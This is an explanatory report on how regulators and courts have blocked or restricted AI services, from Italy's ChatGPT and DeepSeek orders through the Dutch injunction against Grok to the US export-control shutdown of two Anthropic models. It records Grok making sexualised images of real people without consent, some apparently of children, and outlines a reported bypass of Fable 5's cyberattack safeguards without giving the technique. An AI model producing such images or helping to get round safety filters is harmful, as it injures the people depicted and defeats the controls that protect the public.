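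Their evidence that people got around the ban is more convincing. For this part of the first paper, they built a "synthetic" Italy, a weighted average of other countries whose earlier figures matched Italy's. Compared with this average, Italian searches for tools that bypass internet blocks rose significantly, and so did the use of Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from. A VPN was enough to make ChatGPT work again. One Italian developer also put up a site called PizzaGPT, which reached OpenAI's models through the interface the company sells to programmers.

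This evasion made the order a weaker barrier but did not much change its result. The Garante wanted OpenAI to change how it treated people's data, and OpenAI wanted its Italian customers back without the threat of a fine. A block that people could evade still put enough pressure on OpenAI to achieve this, but it would not have kept a dangerous capability away from determined people.

### Italy's order against DeepSeek

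The Garante had less success with DeepSeek, which did not accept its authority. DeepSeek's chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025. On 28 January, the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind it what personal data they collected, where they stored it and whether they used it for training. It gave them 20 days to reply. The app disappeared from the Italian Apple and Google stores on 29 January.

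The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January, the Garante ordered them to stop processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect.

People who had already installed the app could still use it, and DeepSeek's website remained reachable from Italy. The Garante could threaten a fine, but DeepSeek had no office or known assets in Europe from which to collect it. The app stores were the most useful place to intervene, because Apple and Google have a lot to lose in Europe. Berlin's data protection commissioner took this route in June 2025, when she reported the app to both companies as illegal content.

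DeepSeek had also released R1, the open-weight model behind the chatbot's popularity, and other companies were already running copies on their own servers. The order did not cover these copies, but this mattered little because the Garante was worried about personal data going to China. Someone in Italy who ran R1 on a private computer or used a European host sent DeepSeek nothing. If the Garante had been worried about what the model could do, the copies would have made the order nearly useless.

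DeepSeek was more cooperative in South Korea, where the privacy regulator had also raised concerns about its app. The company appointed a local representative, and on 15 February 2025 it suspended new downloads and acknowledged that it had not paid enough attention to Korean law. The app returned to the Korean stores on 28 April after the company changed its privacy policy. Existing users kept their access throughout, so the suspension mainly stopped the user base from growing.

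### Ireland and the data behind Grok

The social network X has its European base in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission normally leads when X may have broken the GDPR. On 7 May 2024, X began using Europeans' public posts to train xAI's chatbot Grok. X later added a setting that let people refuse, but the regulator found that X had used many people's posts before they had that choice.

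In early August, the regulator applied to the Irish High Court under section 134 of the Data Protection Act 2018, a power it had never used before. Unlike the Garante, it had to persuade a judge. Section 134 lets the regulator ask the court to suspend or restrict the use of data when there is an urgent need to protect people's rights.

The judge never had to rule on the application. On 8 August, within days of its filing, X gave the court an undertaking to suspend its use of the European posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August to train Grok. Breaking an undertaking can be contempt of court. X had called the requested order unwarranted and too broad, but in September it agreed to keep to the undertaking permanently, and the regulator ended the case.

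The promise restricted X fairly little. Grok stayed online, and X could still train it on posts from the rest of the world. The promise also came after three months of training. Stopping further use of the excluded posts does not remove what a model has already learned from them, and X did not promise to retrain Grok. The regulator opened a full inquiry into the training in April 2025.

### Why some of these orders were faster than others

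The time before an order varied much more than the time a cooperative company took to obey it.

| Case | How long the problem had existed when the order or promise came | How quickly the company stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 22 days since the accident | The same day in San Francisco |
| Waymo | 177 days since the May incursions, 6 since those on Route 101 | The bar took effect the same day |
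| ChatGPT | 120 days since its launch, 10 since the data leak | One day |
| DeepSeek | 2 days since the regulator's first questions | The website never closed |
| X and Grok | 93 days since the training began | Promised within days of the application |

A permit saves time mostly after the regulator has decided to act. The company can hardly ignore the order, because police can see a driverless car on the road. But a permit doesn't help the regulator find out that something is wrong. The DMV took 11 days to learn how Cruise's car had dragged a woman along a city street, and another 11 to act. Requiring Cruise to report incidents and hand over recordings would probably have saved more time than giving the DMV a stronger power to suspend.

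A company's local office can help or hinder regulators. It gives them someone to summon and assets to seize, which helps explain why X took the Irish application seriously. But in Europe, it can also mean that other countries' regulators wait for the lead regulator to act. Italy could act against OpenAI in days because the company had no European base, but it could do little to DeepSeek for much the same reason.

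Companies accept narrow demands more easily. X could give up three months of European posts without changing what its users saw, and Waymo could stay in business without driving on freeways. X would have had far more reason to fight a demand to withdraw Grok from Europe, and the judge would then have needed evidence about how the model was trained. The regulator got a quick result, but X's narrow promise left the existing model in place.

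These companies probably complied mainly out of self-interest. OpenAI wanted to sell its product in Italy and could meet most of the conditions in a few weeks. Waymo needs the DMV's goodwill to expand, so it stopped freeway rides even in states where nobody had ordered it to. In June 2024, Meta paused its plan to train AI on Europeans' posts at the Irish regulator's request, without being ordered to. All three had a lawful business to protect. A regulator can't count on the same response from an anonymous operator or from a company that has decided to give up the market.

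## Grok's undressing feature and the responses to it

Around 29 December 2025, Elon Musk announced that people on X could use Grok, his company xAI's chatbot, to edit any image posted there. Users soon began asking it to undress strangers in photographs, and Grok's account posted the results publicly. Over the next three months, X and xAI restricted the feature several times, governments in Southeast Asia blocked Grok, regulators opened investigations and a Dutch judge issued a ban. These responses all concerned the same product, which makes their speed and effect easier to compare.

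People could use Grok through its public account on X, a chat window inside X, its own website or a separate app. Many of the early measures covered only the public account, which mattered later in court.

### How many images Grok made

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images on X in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January. It classified a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made in that time, with the help of an AI tool. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 images in the sample were sexualised, 101 of which appeared to show children. Scaled up to the full total, these counts become 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 that appeared to show children.

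If CCDH's sample was random, it was large enough to give the first figure a 95% margin of error of about 1%. The second figure rests on only 101 images, so the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000.

According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) counted as sexualized any photorealistic image of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, as well as more explicit material. It did not examine the prompts or the original photos. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* notes that CCDH therefore couldn't tell which images were edits, or whether the people in them had agreed. If a swimwear model asked Grok to brighten a photo of herself, the edited image would count toward the 3 million, so the figure is not a count of victims.

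Other researchers got similar results for women. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times analysis of 525,000 of the images, estimated that at least 41% were sexualised images of women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal attire in 53% of about 20,000 images. Women made up 81% of that group, or about 43% of all the images. CCDH's estimate of almost 2 million sexualised images of women is also about 43% of its total. This agreement makes the estimates more credible, although all three groups relied at least partly on AI to classify images and could share some errors.

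Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. In the next nine days, it posted more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many.

### The responses on one timeline

Most of the January dates in the table come from Hendrix and Jahangir's *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (2026). Ofcom is Britain's communications regulator.

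| Date in 2026 | Days since launch | Response | What it required or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 January | 5 | Notice from India's IT ministry | X had to prevent the misuse and report what it had done |
| 5 January | 7 | Questions from Ofcom | X had to explain itself by 9 January |
| 8 January | 10 | European Commission order | X had to keep its documents about Grok until the end of the year |
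| 9 January | 11 | First restriction by X | Only paying users could get images from Grok's public account |
| 10 January | 12 | Block in Indonesia | Cut off access to Grok |
| 11 January | 13 | Block in Malaysia | Cut off access until xAI had effective safeguards |
| 12 January | 14 | Ofcom investigation of X | No immediate change |
| 14 January | 16 | California attorney general's investigation | No immediate change |
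| 14 January | 16 | Second restriction by X | The public account was to stop putting real people in revealing clothing |
| 20 January | 22 | Further restrictions by xAI | Similar limits for the website and the chat window in X |
| 26 January | 28 | European Commission investigation of X | No immediate change |
| 4 February | 37 | Demand from Offlimits | Asked the companies to stop; their lawyers replied on 6 March |
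| 19 February | 52 | Offlimits files in Amsterdam | The court set a hearing date the same day |
| 12 March | 73 | Hearing | None |
| 26 March | 87 | Judgment | Banned the undressing of Dutch residents and set daily penalties |

X's restriction of the feature to paying users on 9 January probably prevented more images than anything an authority did. Conger and colleagues, who date the change to 8 January, report that it significantly reduced the number of images. After the second restriction, Grok's account did not respond to most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. On 16 January, The Guardian reported that Grok could still turn photos of clothed women into sexualised videos and post them on X.

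It is hard to tell which outside pressure produced these changes. Andrews notes in *Pressure on Grok mounts after UK speeds up sexual deepfake ban* that X tightened the tool shortly after California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened his investigation. Bonta had also written to Musk that Grok might be breaking state laws on decency and child sexual abuse material. But by then two countries had blocked Grok, and Ofcom had warned that X could face a fine or a ban in Britain. X also had commercial reasons to act, since the publicity was terrible.

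### Blocks and investigations

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok faster than any court acted, but the blocks also cut off every lawful use of the chatbot. They protected local people only from local users, so someone in Texas could still ask Grok to undress a woman in Jakarta in a photo.

As with ChatGPT in Italy, the loss of a market may have mattered more than the barrier itself. Intelligibberish's *Grok's Deepfake Reckoning* (2026) reports that the Philippines also briefly blocked Grok and restored access on 21 January after xAI promised to remove certain tools. The website is not very reliable, as it dates the Indonesian and Malaysian blocks later than reports from the time do.

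Ofcom responded early but had no quick way to stop the feature. It contacted X a week after the launch, gave it four days to answer and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. The law then required Ofcom to gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and let X respond before it reached a final one. Ofcom (2026) said this typically takes months. It could have asked a court to make broadband providers block X, but the legal test for that is strict, and the block would have affected every British user.

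Ofcom also found a gap in its powers. Britain's Online Safety Act covers services where users share content with each other, search services and pornography sites. A chatbot that makes an image for one person without searching the web generally falls outside the Act unless the image is pornographic, in which case the provider's main duty is to check users' ages. Ofcom therefore said on 3 February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. Three days later, a new law made it an offence in Britain to create such images or ask for them, but the law is aimed at individual users.

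In October, nine months after opening the case, Ofcom narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content and user complaints, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. The investigation was still open.

The European Commission was examining whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform. EU law lets the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases, but the Commission opened its investigation without ordering any. Ireland's data protection regulator, which had gone to court in 2024 over Grok's training data, opened an investigation in February.

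Apple and Google could have acted within hours. Three US senators asked them on 9 January to enforce their app stores' rules against this kind of content. Engadget reported almost two weeks later that both companies still offered the Grok app, though they had removed similar apps from other developers. Removing the Grok app would have stopped new downloads but would not have affected Grok's public account, which people could use in a browser.

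CCDH's estimate implies an average of about 273,000 sexualised images a day. Reuters reported the surge in these images on 3 January. A court order stopping them from the next day would have prevented about 1.4 million images before X's first restriction took effect, assuming an even daily rate, but nobody had asked for one.

### How Offlimits got its case heard

Offlimits sued because it thought regulators were moving too slowly, according to *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026). A Dutch victim support fund backed the case. Offlimits filed 52 days after the launch. The court held the hearing 21 days later and ruled 14 days after that, for a total of 87 days, although the judge could have given a bare ruling sooner.

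The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) begins with jurisdiction because all three defendants were foreign. X.AI and X Corp. are American, and X Internet Unlimited Company, which runs X in Europe, is Irish. The GDPR lets people go to court in the country where they live to sue whoever is responsible for processing their data. Digitally undressing someone in a photo involves processing that person's data, and xAI's European privacy policy named xAI as the company responsible for Dutch residents' data.

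Data protection law does not cover all the sexual images of children that Grok can make, because some depict children who don't exist. For those images, Offlimits relied on the Dutch law of civil wrongs. The court could hear that claim against the Irish company because the alleged damage occurred in the Netherlands. It could hear the remaining claims against the American companies because the claims were so closely connected that it made sense to decide them together.

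The judge also accepted that Offlimits could sue on behalf of people it had never met. Dutch law applies a lighter test to foundations that sue in the public interest. Offlimits did not ask for damages, and it did not have to name the people it represented or show how many there were. The law also requires an attempt to negotiate before suing, and the companies objected that Offlimits had not tried hard enough. The judge pointed out that the companies did not at first answer its demand of 4 February and invited it to talk only after it served the summons.

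### Why doubt was enough

The companies said they shared Offlimits' aims, so the dispute was mostly about whether their safeguards worked. On 6 March, their lawyers "categorically" rejected any suggestion that Grok still allowed sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent. The two sides met on 9 March. Later that day, Offlimits used Grok to make a sexualised video from a photo of a real person, and Grok did not check whether that person had consented.

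One video is enough to disprove a claim that such images were impossible, though it can't show how often the safeguards failed. The companies had also weakened their own position. They told the court that Grok could not make child sexual abuse material, but also that nobody could technically guarantee 100% compliance. They did not explain why the measures they listed covered the website and the tools inside X but apparently not the separate app.

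The companies replied that they had repeated Offlimits' prompts and that the chat window in X refused them. The judge found this insufficient, which seems right because a chatbot can respond differently to the same prompt the next time, and the website or app may have had weaker filters.

Offlimits had also submitted images of a fictional girl whom it described as about 14. The judge did not decide whether the images were illegal, because a fictional person's age cannot be established, but thought they left doubt about the safeguards for children. The companies had not tested prompts that mentioned a child's age, because doing so is illegal. That is a good reason not to run the test, but it left them little basis for being so certain about the result.

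In effect, Offlimits had to raise a reasonable doubt about the safeguards, and the companies then had to dispel it. This division was sensible because xAI could examine its filters and its records of refused requests, while Offlimits could only test the product from outside. The companies could fairly complain that they received the examples only on 11 March, the day before the hearing, but they had waited more than a month to answer the original demand.

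Offlimits might have had more difficulty in a US court. Under *Winter*, it would have had to show that further irreparable harm was likely, and a judge might have asked how common such images still were.

### Whether users are responsible

The companies also argued that users make the images and Grok is only their tool. Ireland's communications minister had said much the same in January. The judge held that this argument did not prevent an injunction, because xAI controlled what the image generator could do and was therefore the appropriate party to prevent unlawful images, whether or not it was also liable for them.

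This reasoning separates blame from control, which is useful in an emergency because a court can quickly identify who is able to change the software, even if it might need years to decide who should compensate a victim. Suing thousands of anonymous users could not have stopped the images. Jahangir compares the ruling with a December 2025 decision in which the EU's highest court held a website responsible under the GDPR for personal data in a user's advertisement. In her view, the Dutch case goes further because Grok makes the content itself.

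xAI has continued to press the point. In July, it sued a man in South Carolina who had allegedly used Grok to generate child sexual abuse material, its first case of this kind, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible for what*.

### Whom the order protected

The order prohibits xAI from creating or distributing sexual images made by partly or fully undressing people who live in the Netherlands, unless they have given express consent. It also prohibits xAI from producing or distributing child sexual abuse material in the Netherlands. The Irish company may not offer Grok on X while xAI breaches either ban.

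X Corp. got a narrower order because it is American and offers no service in the Netherlands. The order bars it from offering Grok while xAI breaches the ban on undressing Dutch residents. The judge reasoned that these residents suffer the damage in the Netherlands even if the image spreads abroad. But a Dutch court had no power to rule on images of fictional children that X Corp. distributed outside the Netherlands.

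Offlimits (2026) announced that Grok could no longer offer the undressing feature anywhere in the world, because Grok doesn't check where the people in photos live. That conclusion is not in the judgment, but the practical argument for it is strong. Blocking Dutch users would not be enough, since someone in Canada could upload a photo of a Dutch colleague. Unless xAI can reliably recognise Dutch residents, it has to refuse such requests everywhere or risk a penalty.

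The Australian regulator failed to get a worldwide order against X partly because it wanted to control what people everywhere could see. The Dutch order protects only residents of the Netherlands, and any benefit to others is incidental. The US Supreme Court gives a similar example, in which an order to turn down loud music for one neighbour also gives the others quiet. The Dutch order also sets a less worrying precedent because it restricts material that few governments would defend.

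### What the penalties could achieve

Each of the three companies owes Offlimits €100,000 for every day it fails to comply, up to €10 million. The judge justified the penalties partly by citing the companies' flat denials, and added that they would owe nothing if they had really made these images impossible.

Even an honest company could owe penalties under the order, because no filter is perfect. If people made 10,000 attempts a day to undress Dutch residents and Grok blocked 99.99% of them, one would still succeed on an average day, and xAI could owe the full daily amount. Dutch law gives xAI some protection by letting a judge reduce or lift a penalty if compliance proves impossible, but xAI would have to return to court to get that relief.

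It is also unclear what counts as a breach by X. Golunova reads the judgment as barring Grok from the platform for as long as people can exploit it to make illegal images. On that reading, one successful test might put X in breach every day until xAI fixes the weakness. The order, however, refers to periods when Grok acts in breach of the bans. Read literally, this would put X in breach only while Grok was making or distributing forbidden images.

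The judgment shows signs of hasty drafting. The judge told X Corp. to confirm in writing that it had complied with paragraph 5.4, which sets xAI's penalty, but the ban on X Corp. is in paragraph 5.5. The official Dutch text, Rechtbank Amsterdam's *Vonnis in kort geding* (2026), contains the same error. Jahangir reports that the companies had ten working days after service to confirm compliance, but the judgment sets no deadline for this.

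The penalties should be easier to collect from the Irish company than from the American ones, because courts in EU countries generally have to enforce each other's judgments. US courts have no duty to enforce Dutch judgments. A Dutch court would have to fix the final amount of the penalty before an Irish court could enforce it.

### What the order added

Most of the first wave had passed long before the judgment. The court took 35 days, so even if Offlimits had sued on the day of the launch, the judgment would have come on 2 February, 13 days after the last of xAI's January restrictions.

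But Grok was still producing intimate images of real people. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok on X between 19 February and 27 March, almost exactly the period of the Dutch case. They examined 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. An AI model flagged likely intimate images of real people, and a person checked each one. They confirmed 1,526 cases (3.05%) in which a user had asked for such an image and Grok had complied. Excluding the 57 cases in which users presented themselves as the person in the photo lowers the share to 2.94%.

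These cases occurred throughout the five weeks, with no single spike. Fontana and colleagues collected only a sample, so the real number was higher than their average of about 41 a day. Their 3% can't be compared directly with CCDH's 65%, because they counted only explicit requests to sexualise a real person, while CCDH counted all swimwear. The study also missed anything people made privately on Grok's website or app, where Conger and colleagues found in January that sexual content was still available.

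By March, then, the harm was occurring at a more or less steady rate, and an order can still prevent most of a steady harm even if it comes late. Fontana and colleagues also found that nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases. X could have suspended those users without a court order.

Their data end one day after the judgment, so they can't show whether it reduced the number of images. There seems to be no public report that the companies confirmed their compliance, paid a penalty or appealed. The usual four-week deadline for an appeal passed on 23 April. xAI may have quietly complied, or there may have been a breach that nobody has proved.

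Later events suggest that the Dutch order did not settle the matter worldwide. In July, the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court in London to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making*). xAI also changed Grok in Minnesota because of a state ban it was challenging in court. It would have had less to change if it had already disabled all undressing to comply with the Dutch order, though Minnesota's law is broader and covers even images made with consent.

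The Dutch order also did little about images already in circulation, because it told the X companies to stop offering Grok while it broke the rules but did not require them to find and delete images Grok had already made. CCDH found that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still on X on 15 January, and that some remained available at their direct web addresses after X had removed the posts.

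The order added a financial reason for xAI to keep its safeguards working after public attention had moved on. It also covered the separate app, which xAI's list of measures had left out and Ofcom could not fully investigate. The order's effect depends on whether anyone checks that it is followed, but the judge required the companies only to describe their compliance in a letter to Offlimits. Regular tests by an independent expert, with the consent of the people in the photos, could have shown whether the ban on undressing worked.

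## The June 2026 order that took two AI models offline

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department took two of the world's most capable AI models offline three days after their release, without going to court. It used an is-informed letter, a notice to one company that it now needs a licence to export a named item. By comparison, Grok's undressing feature had been running for 87 days when a Dutch judge banned it.

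### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to have a licence to give any foreign national access to either model. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone late that evening, according to Fortune (2026).

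On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. The department lifted all the controls on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day, after about 19 days without it.

Ten days before the first letter, a presidential order set up a voluntary scheme that let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly created no licensing requirement, but the department could still impose one on a single company through its existing power to send is-informed letters.

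### How an is-informed letter works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of technology with both civilian and military uses. It normally publishes a list of the items that need a licence. Changing the list takes time and gives exporters warning, so they could ship before the change.

An is-informed letter avoids both problems. BIS decides that an export carries an unacceptable risk, such as a hostile intelligence service getting the item, and writes confidentially to the exporter. The exporter needs a licence from the moment it receives the letter, and wilfully exporting without one can bring up to 20 years in prison. The exporter can apply for a licence or ask BIS to reconsider, but the requirement does not expire automatically.

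The department doesn't hold a hearing before it sends the letter, because the letter is meant to stop a shipment before it leaves. Congress also exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies. Someone who sues over an is-informed letter usually has to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that its decision was unreasonable.

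BIS has sent these letters fairly regularly to chip companies about particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Such a letter stops sales to one buyer while the company's other business continues, but the June letter applied to every foreign national in the world.

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the letter's two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A BIS regulation also lets the department require a licence when an item might end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

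### Why Americans lost access too

US export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic therefore couldn't comply by blocking foreign internet addresses, as X had done in Australia. It would have had to identify and exclude foreign nationals inside the United States, such as a Canadian engineer working in Texas, unless they were permanent US residents. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for all customers.

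The Dutch order against Grok may have had a similar side effect, but it would mostly have stopped undressing requests, while Anthropic's shutdown mostly stopped ordinary work. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say it may collect customers' citizenship and nationality. That could make a similar future order more precise, though millions of people would have to give up more personal data.

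The letter also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out that export controls could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The 26 June letter exempted Anthropic's foreign staff for Mythos 5 but did not mention Fable 5, the model with the reported weakness.

### What the Amazon report showed

The government gave Anthropic no details in the letter. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest version of its case. In Rozenshtein's summary of his account, a trusted partner of both sides demonstrated the bypass, officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

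Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the technique worked only for a narrow kind of request and turned up a few minor software flaws that were already known. On 30 June, the company added a detail the statement had left out: in one case, the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

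Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If these results are right, a foreign attacker could have used Kimi to do everything in the report despite the order. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the outcome. But anyone with Amazon's report, including the government, could repeat the tests, so a false claim would have been risky.

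A better argument for the order is that there might be a broader way past Fable 5's safeguards than the one in the report. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model underneath, so only its safeguards kept this ability from the public. An official who has just seen one bypass might reasonably worry about a broader one, and a few days of testing couldn't rule that out. Anthropic thinks someone will probably find a broad bypass eventually.

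This argument is too broad because it would apply equally to almost any new frontier model. Anthropic said that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all releases. Outside testers had taken part in thousands of hours of attacks on Fable's safeguards before launch, and none had found a bypass that unlocked a wide range of cyberattack abilities.

Outside experts mostly criticised the order for being so broad and unexplained. An independent reviewer cited in a customer's lawsuit called the government's action "way out of line", according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Mayer Brown thought the reported abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but found no precedent for a licence requirement that covered every foreigner. Although Rozenshtein had filed a brief for Anthropic in its case against the Pentagon,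 he called the legal framework plausible on its face and the facts murky.

Just Security questioned why the department had singled out Anthropic, whose dispute with the Pentagon was still in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth added to the suspicion by publicly celebrating the order. But the government was also worried about other companies. HSF Kramer cites reports that in late June the government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved organisations first. That was a request made before launch, whereas Anthropic received an order after it had released its models.

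### Whether using a model counts as an export

Fable 5 users send questions over the internet and get answers back. The model's parameters, the numbers needed to run a copy, stay on the servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this exchange as releasing the model's technology. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not by itself a release. It also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely is not an export.

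In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access. That is further evidence against the department, since the House would hardly have needed the bill if BIS already had that power.

The government could reply that a model's answers reveal part of the model. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay answers with an analogy to ordinary programs. Engineers can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, but the rule on releases to foreigners in the United States doesn't cover that version.

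Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might itself be controlled technology, because the rules cover information needed to develop certain restricted items. That theory could support an order against particular kinds of answers, but the June letter restricted the models as a whole and didn't name any.

The regulation on military intelligence is also a poor fit, because it concerns a short list of countries and the department used it to cut off Canadians.

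The department could probably restrict the few foreign employees who handled the parameters, since parameters are the clearest example of controlled technology. But it probably exceeded its powers by applying the order to ordinary customers, who were nearly everyone affected.

No court seems to have decided the question. Anthropic chose to negotiate. The Next Web (2026) reported that one of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access, and said it would seek an injunction. The department lifted the controls a week later without conceding any legal point, and it could send a similar letter to another company at any time. Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly alternative: BIS would publish a temporary control based on what a model can do, so that every developer would know the threshold.

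### Free speech and the missing hearing

Legion also argued that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from economic sanctions. That protection limits a statute the department didn't rely on, so it probably wouldn't decide the case. The export rules have their own exception for published software, which the *Harvard Law Review* essay considers a plausible defence. But a challenger who argues that customers with remote access never receive the model can't easily also claim that Anthropic has published it.

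The First Amendment itself may offer a stronger argument. A licence requirement for receiving information looks like a prior restraint, and the judges in *Bernstein* first treated the licensing of encryption code as one. The government would answer, as in *Corley*, that it was restricting what the software does. That argument works when the software is used to find security flaws, but the order also stopped a foreign student in Boston from getting help with an essay. A judge would probably avoid the constitutional question by first deciding whether the department had the power to send the letter.

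The government has a reasonable due process case for acting before giving notice. Anyone who learned of the bypass could use it within minutes, so a week's notice would have prolonged the exposure by a week. If Sacks is right that officials had already asked for a fix, Anthropic also had an informal warning.

The lack of an explanation afterwards is much harder to justify. The department could have sent its evidence the next morning and set a date for reviewing the order without delaying the order itself. Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a law with a fair and transparent process, and that this order did not meet that standard.

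### What the shutdown accomplished

The order worked within hours because Anthropic controlled access to both models and wanted to obey the law. The same letter would not have stopped people from running a model they had already downloaded.

The order's imprecision was a much bigger problem. Anthropic said it was recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people because of one narrow bypass. A more precise order could have required it to send risky cybersecurity requests to an older model and leave everything else running. Anthropic eventually did roughly that by training a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to its older model, Opus 4.8. The filter also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

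Blocking 99% of attempts is less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that whatever gets through is too vague to help an attacker, and its monitoring might detect the repeated attempts.

The shutdown also gave the government leverage. The controls ended after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, report serious bypasses quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Italy's order against ChatGPT had given regulators similar leverage. Whether Anthropic would have made the same promises without a shutdown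 depends on whether it had actually refused to fix the bypass, and the two sides disagree about how serious the bypass was.

No public evidence shows that the order prevented an attack. To prevent one, it would have had to stop someone who knew of a bypass, was getting help from Fable that other models couldn't give, and would have used that help in an attack during those 19 days. Anthropic's tests suggest that the technique in Amazon's report offered no such help. The company also says that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the company is describing the centre's view accurately, it is hard to see what danger the shutdown removed. The government may have had secret evidence, or the pause may have kept someone from discovering a worse bypass, but outsiders can't assess either possibility.

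The order also harmed security, because the partners who had Mythos 5 were using it for defence and lost it for two weeks. Any flaws they would have found and repaired in that time stayed open longer, while attackers could still use other companies' models.

### The Pentagon designation

The June order ended before any judge ruled on it, so the best guide to how courts review this kind of power is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. The terms for military use forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025, the Department of War asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

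At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk if it did not agree within three days. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that he also threatened nearly the opposite, to declare the company essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

When the deadline came, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", even on work unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 alone.

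Hegseth relied on two statutes. One of them allows challenges only in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Who might pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Early ruling | Preliminary injunction on 26 March | Stay refused on 8 April |
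| Final ruling | For Anthropic on 27 August | For the government on 25 September, by two votes to one |
| Did Anthropic need a hearing first? | Yes, because the government had shown no urgency | No, because it got prompt notice and could respond afterwards |

### The ruling in California

Judge Lin granted a preliminary injunction in March after finding it likely that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. By August, the judge had the Pentagon's full record and called it "slim". The whole rationale was in one four-page memo, dated three days after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. On 4 March, the official who wrote the memo emailed Anthropic about a new contract and said "we are very close here".

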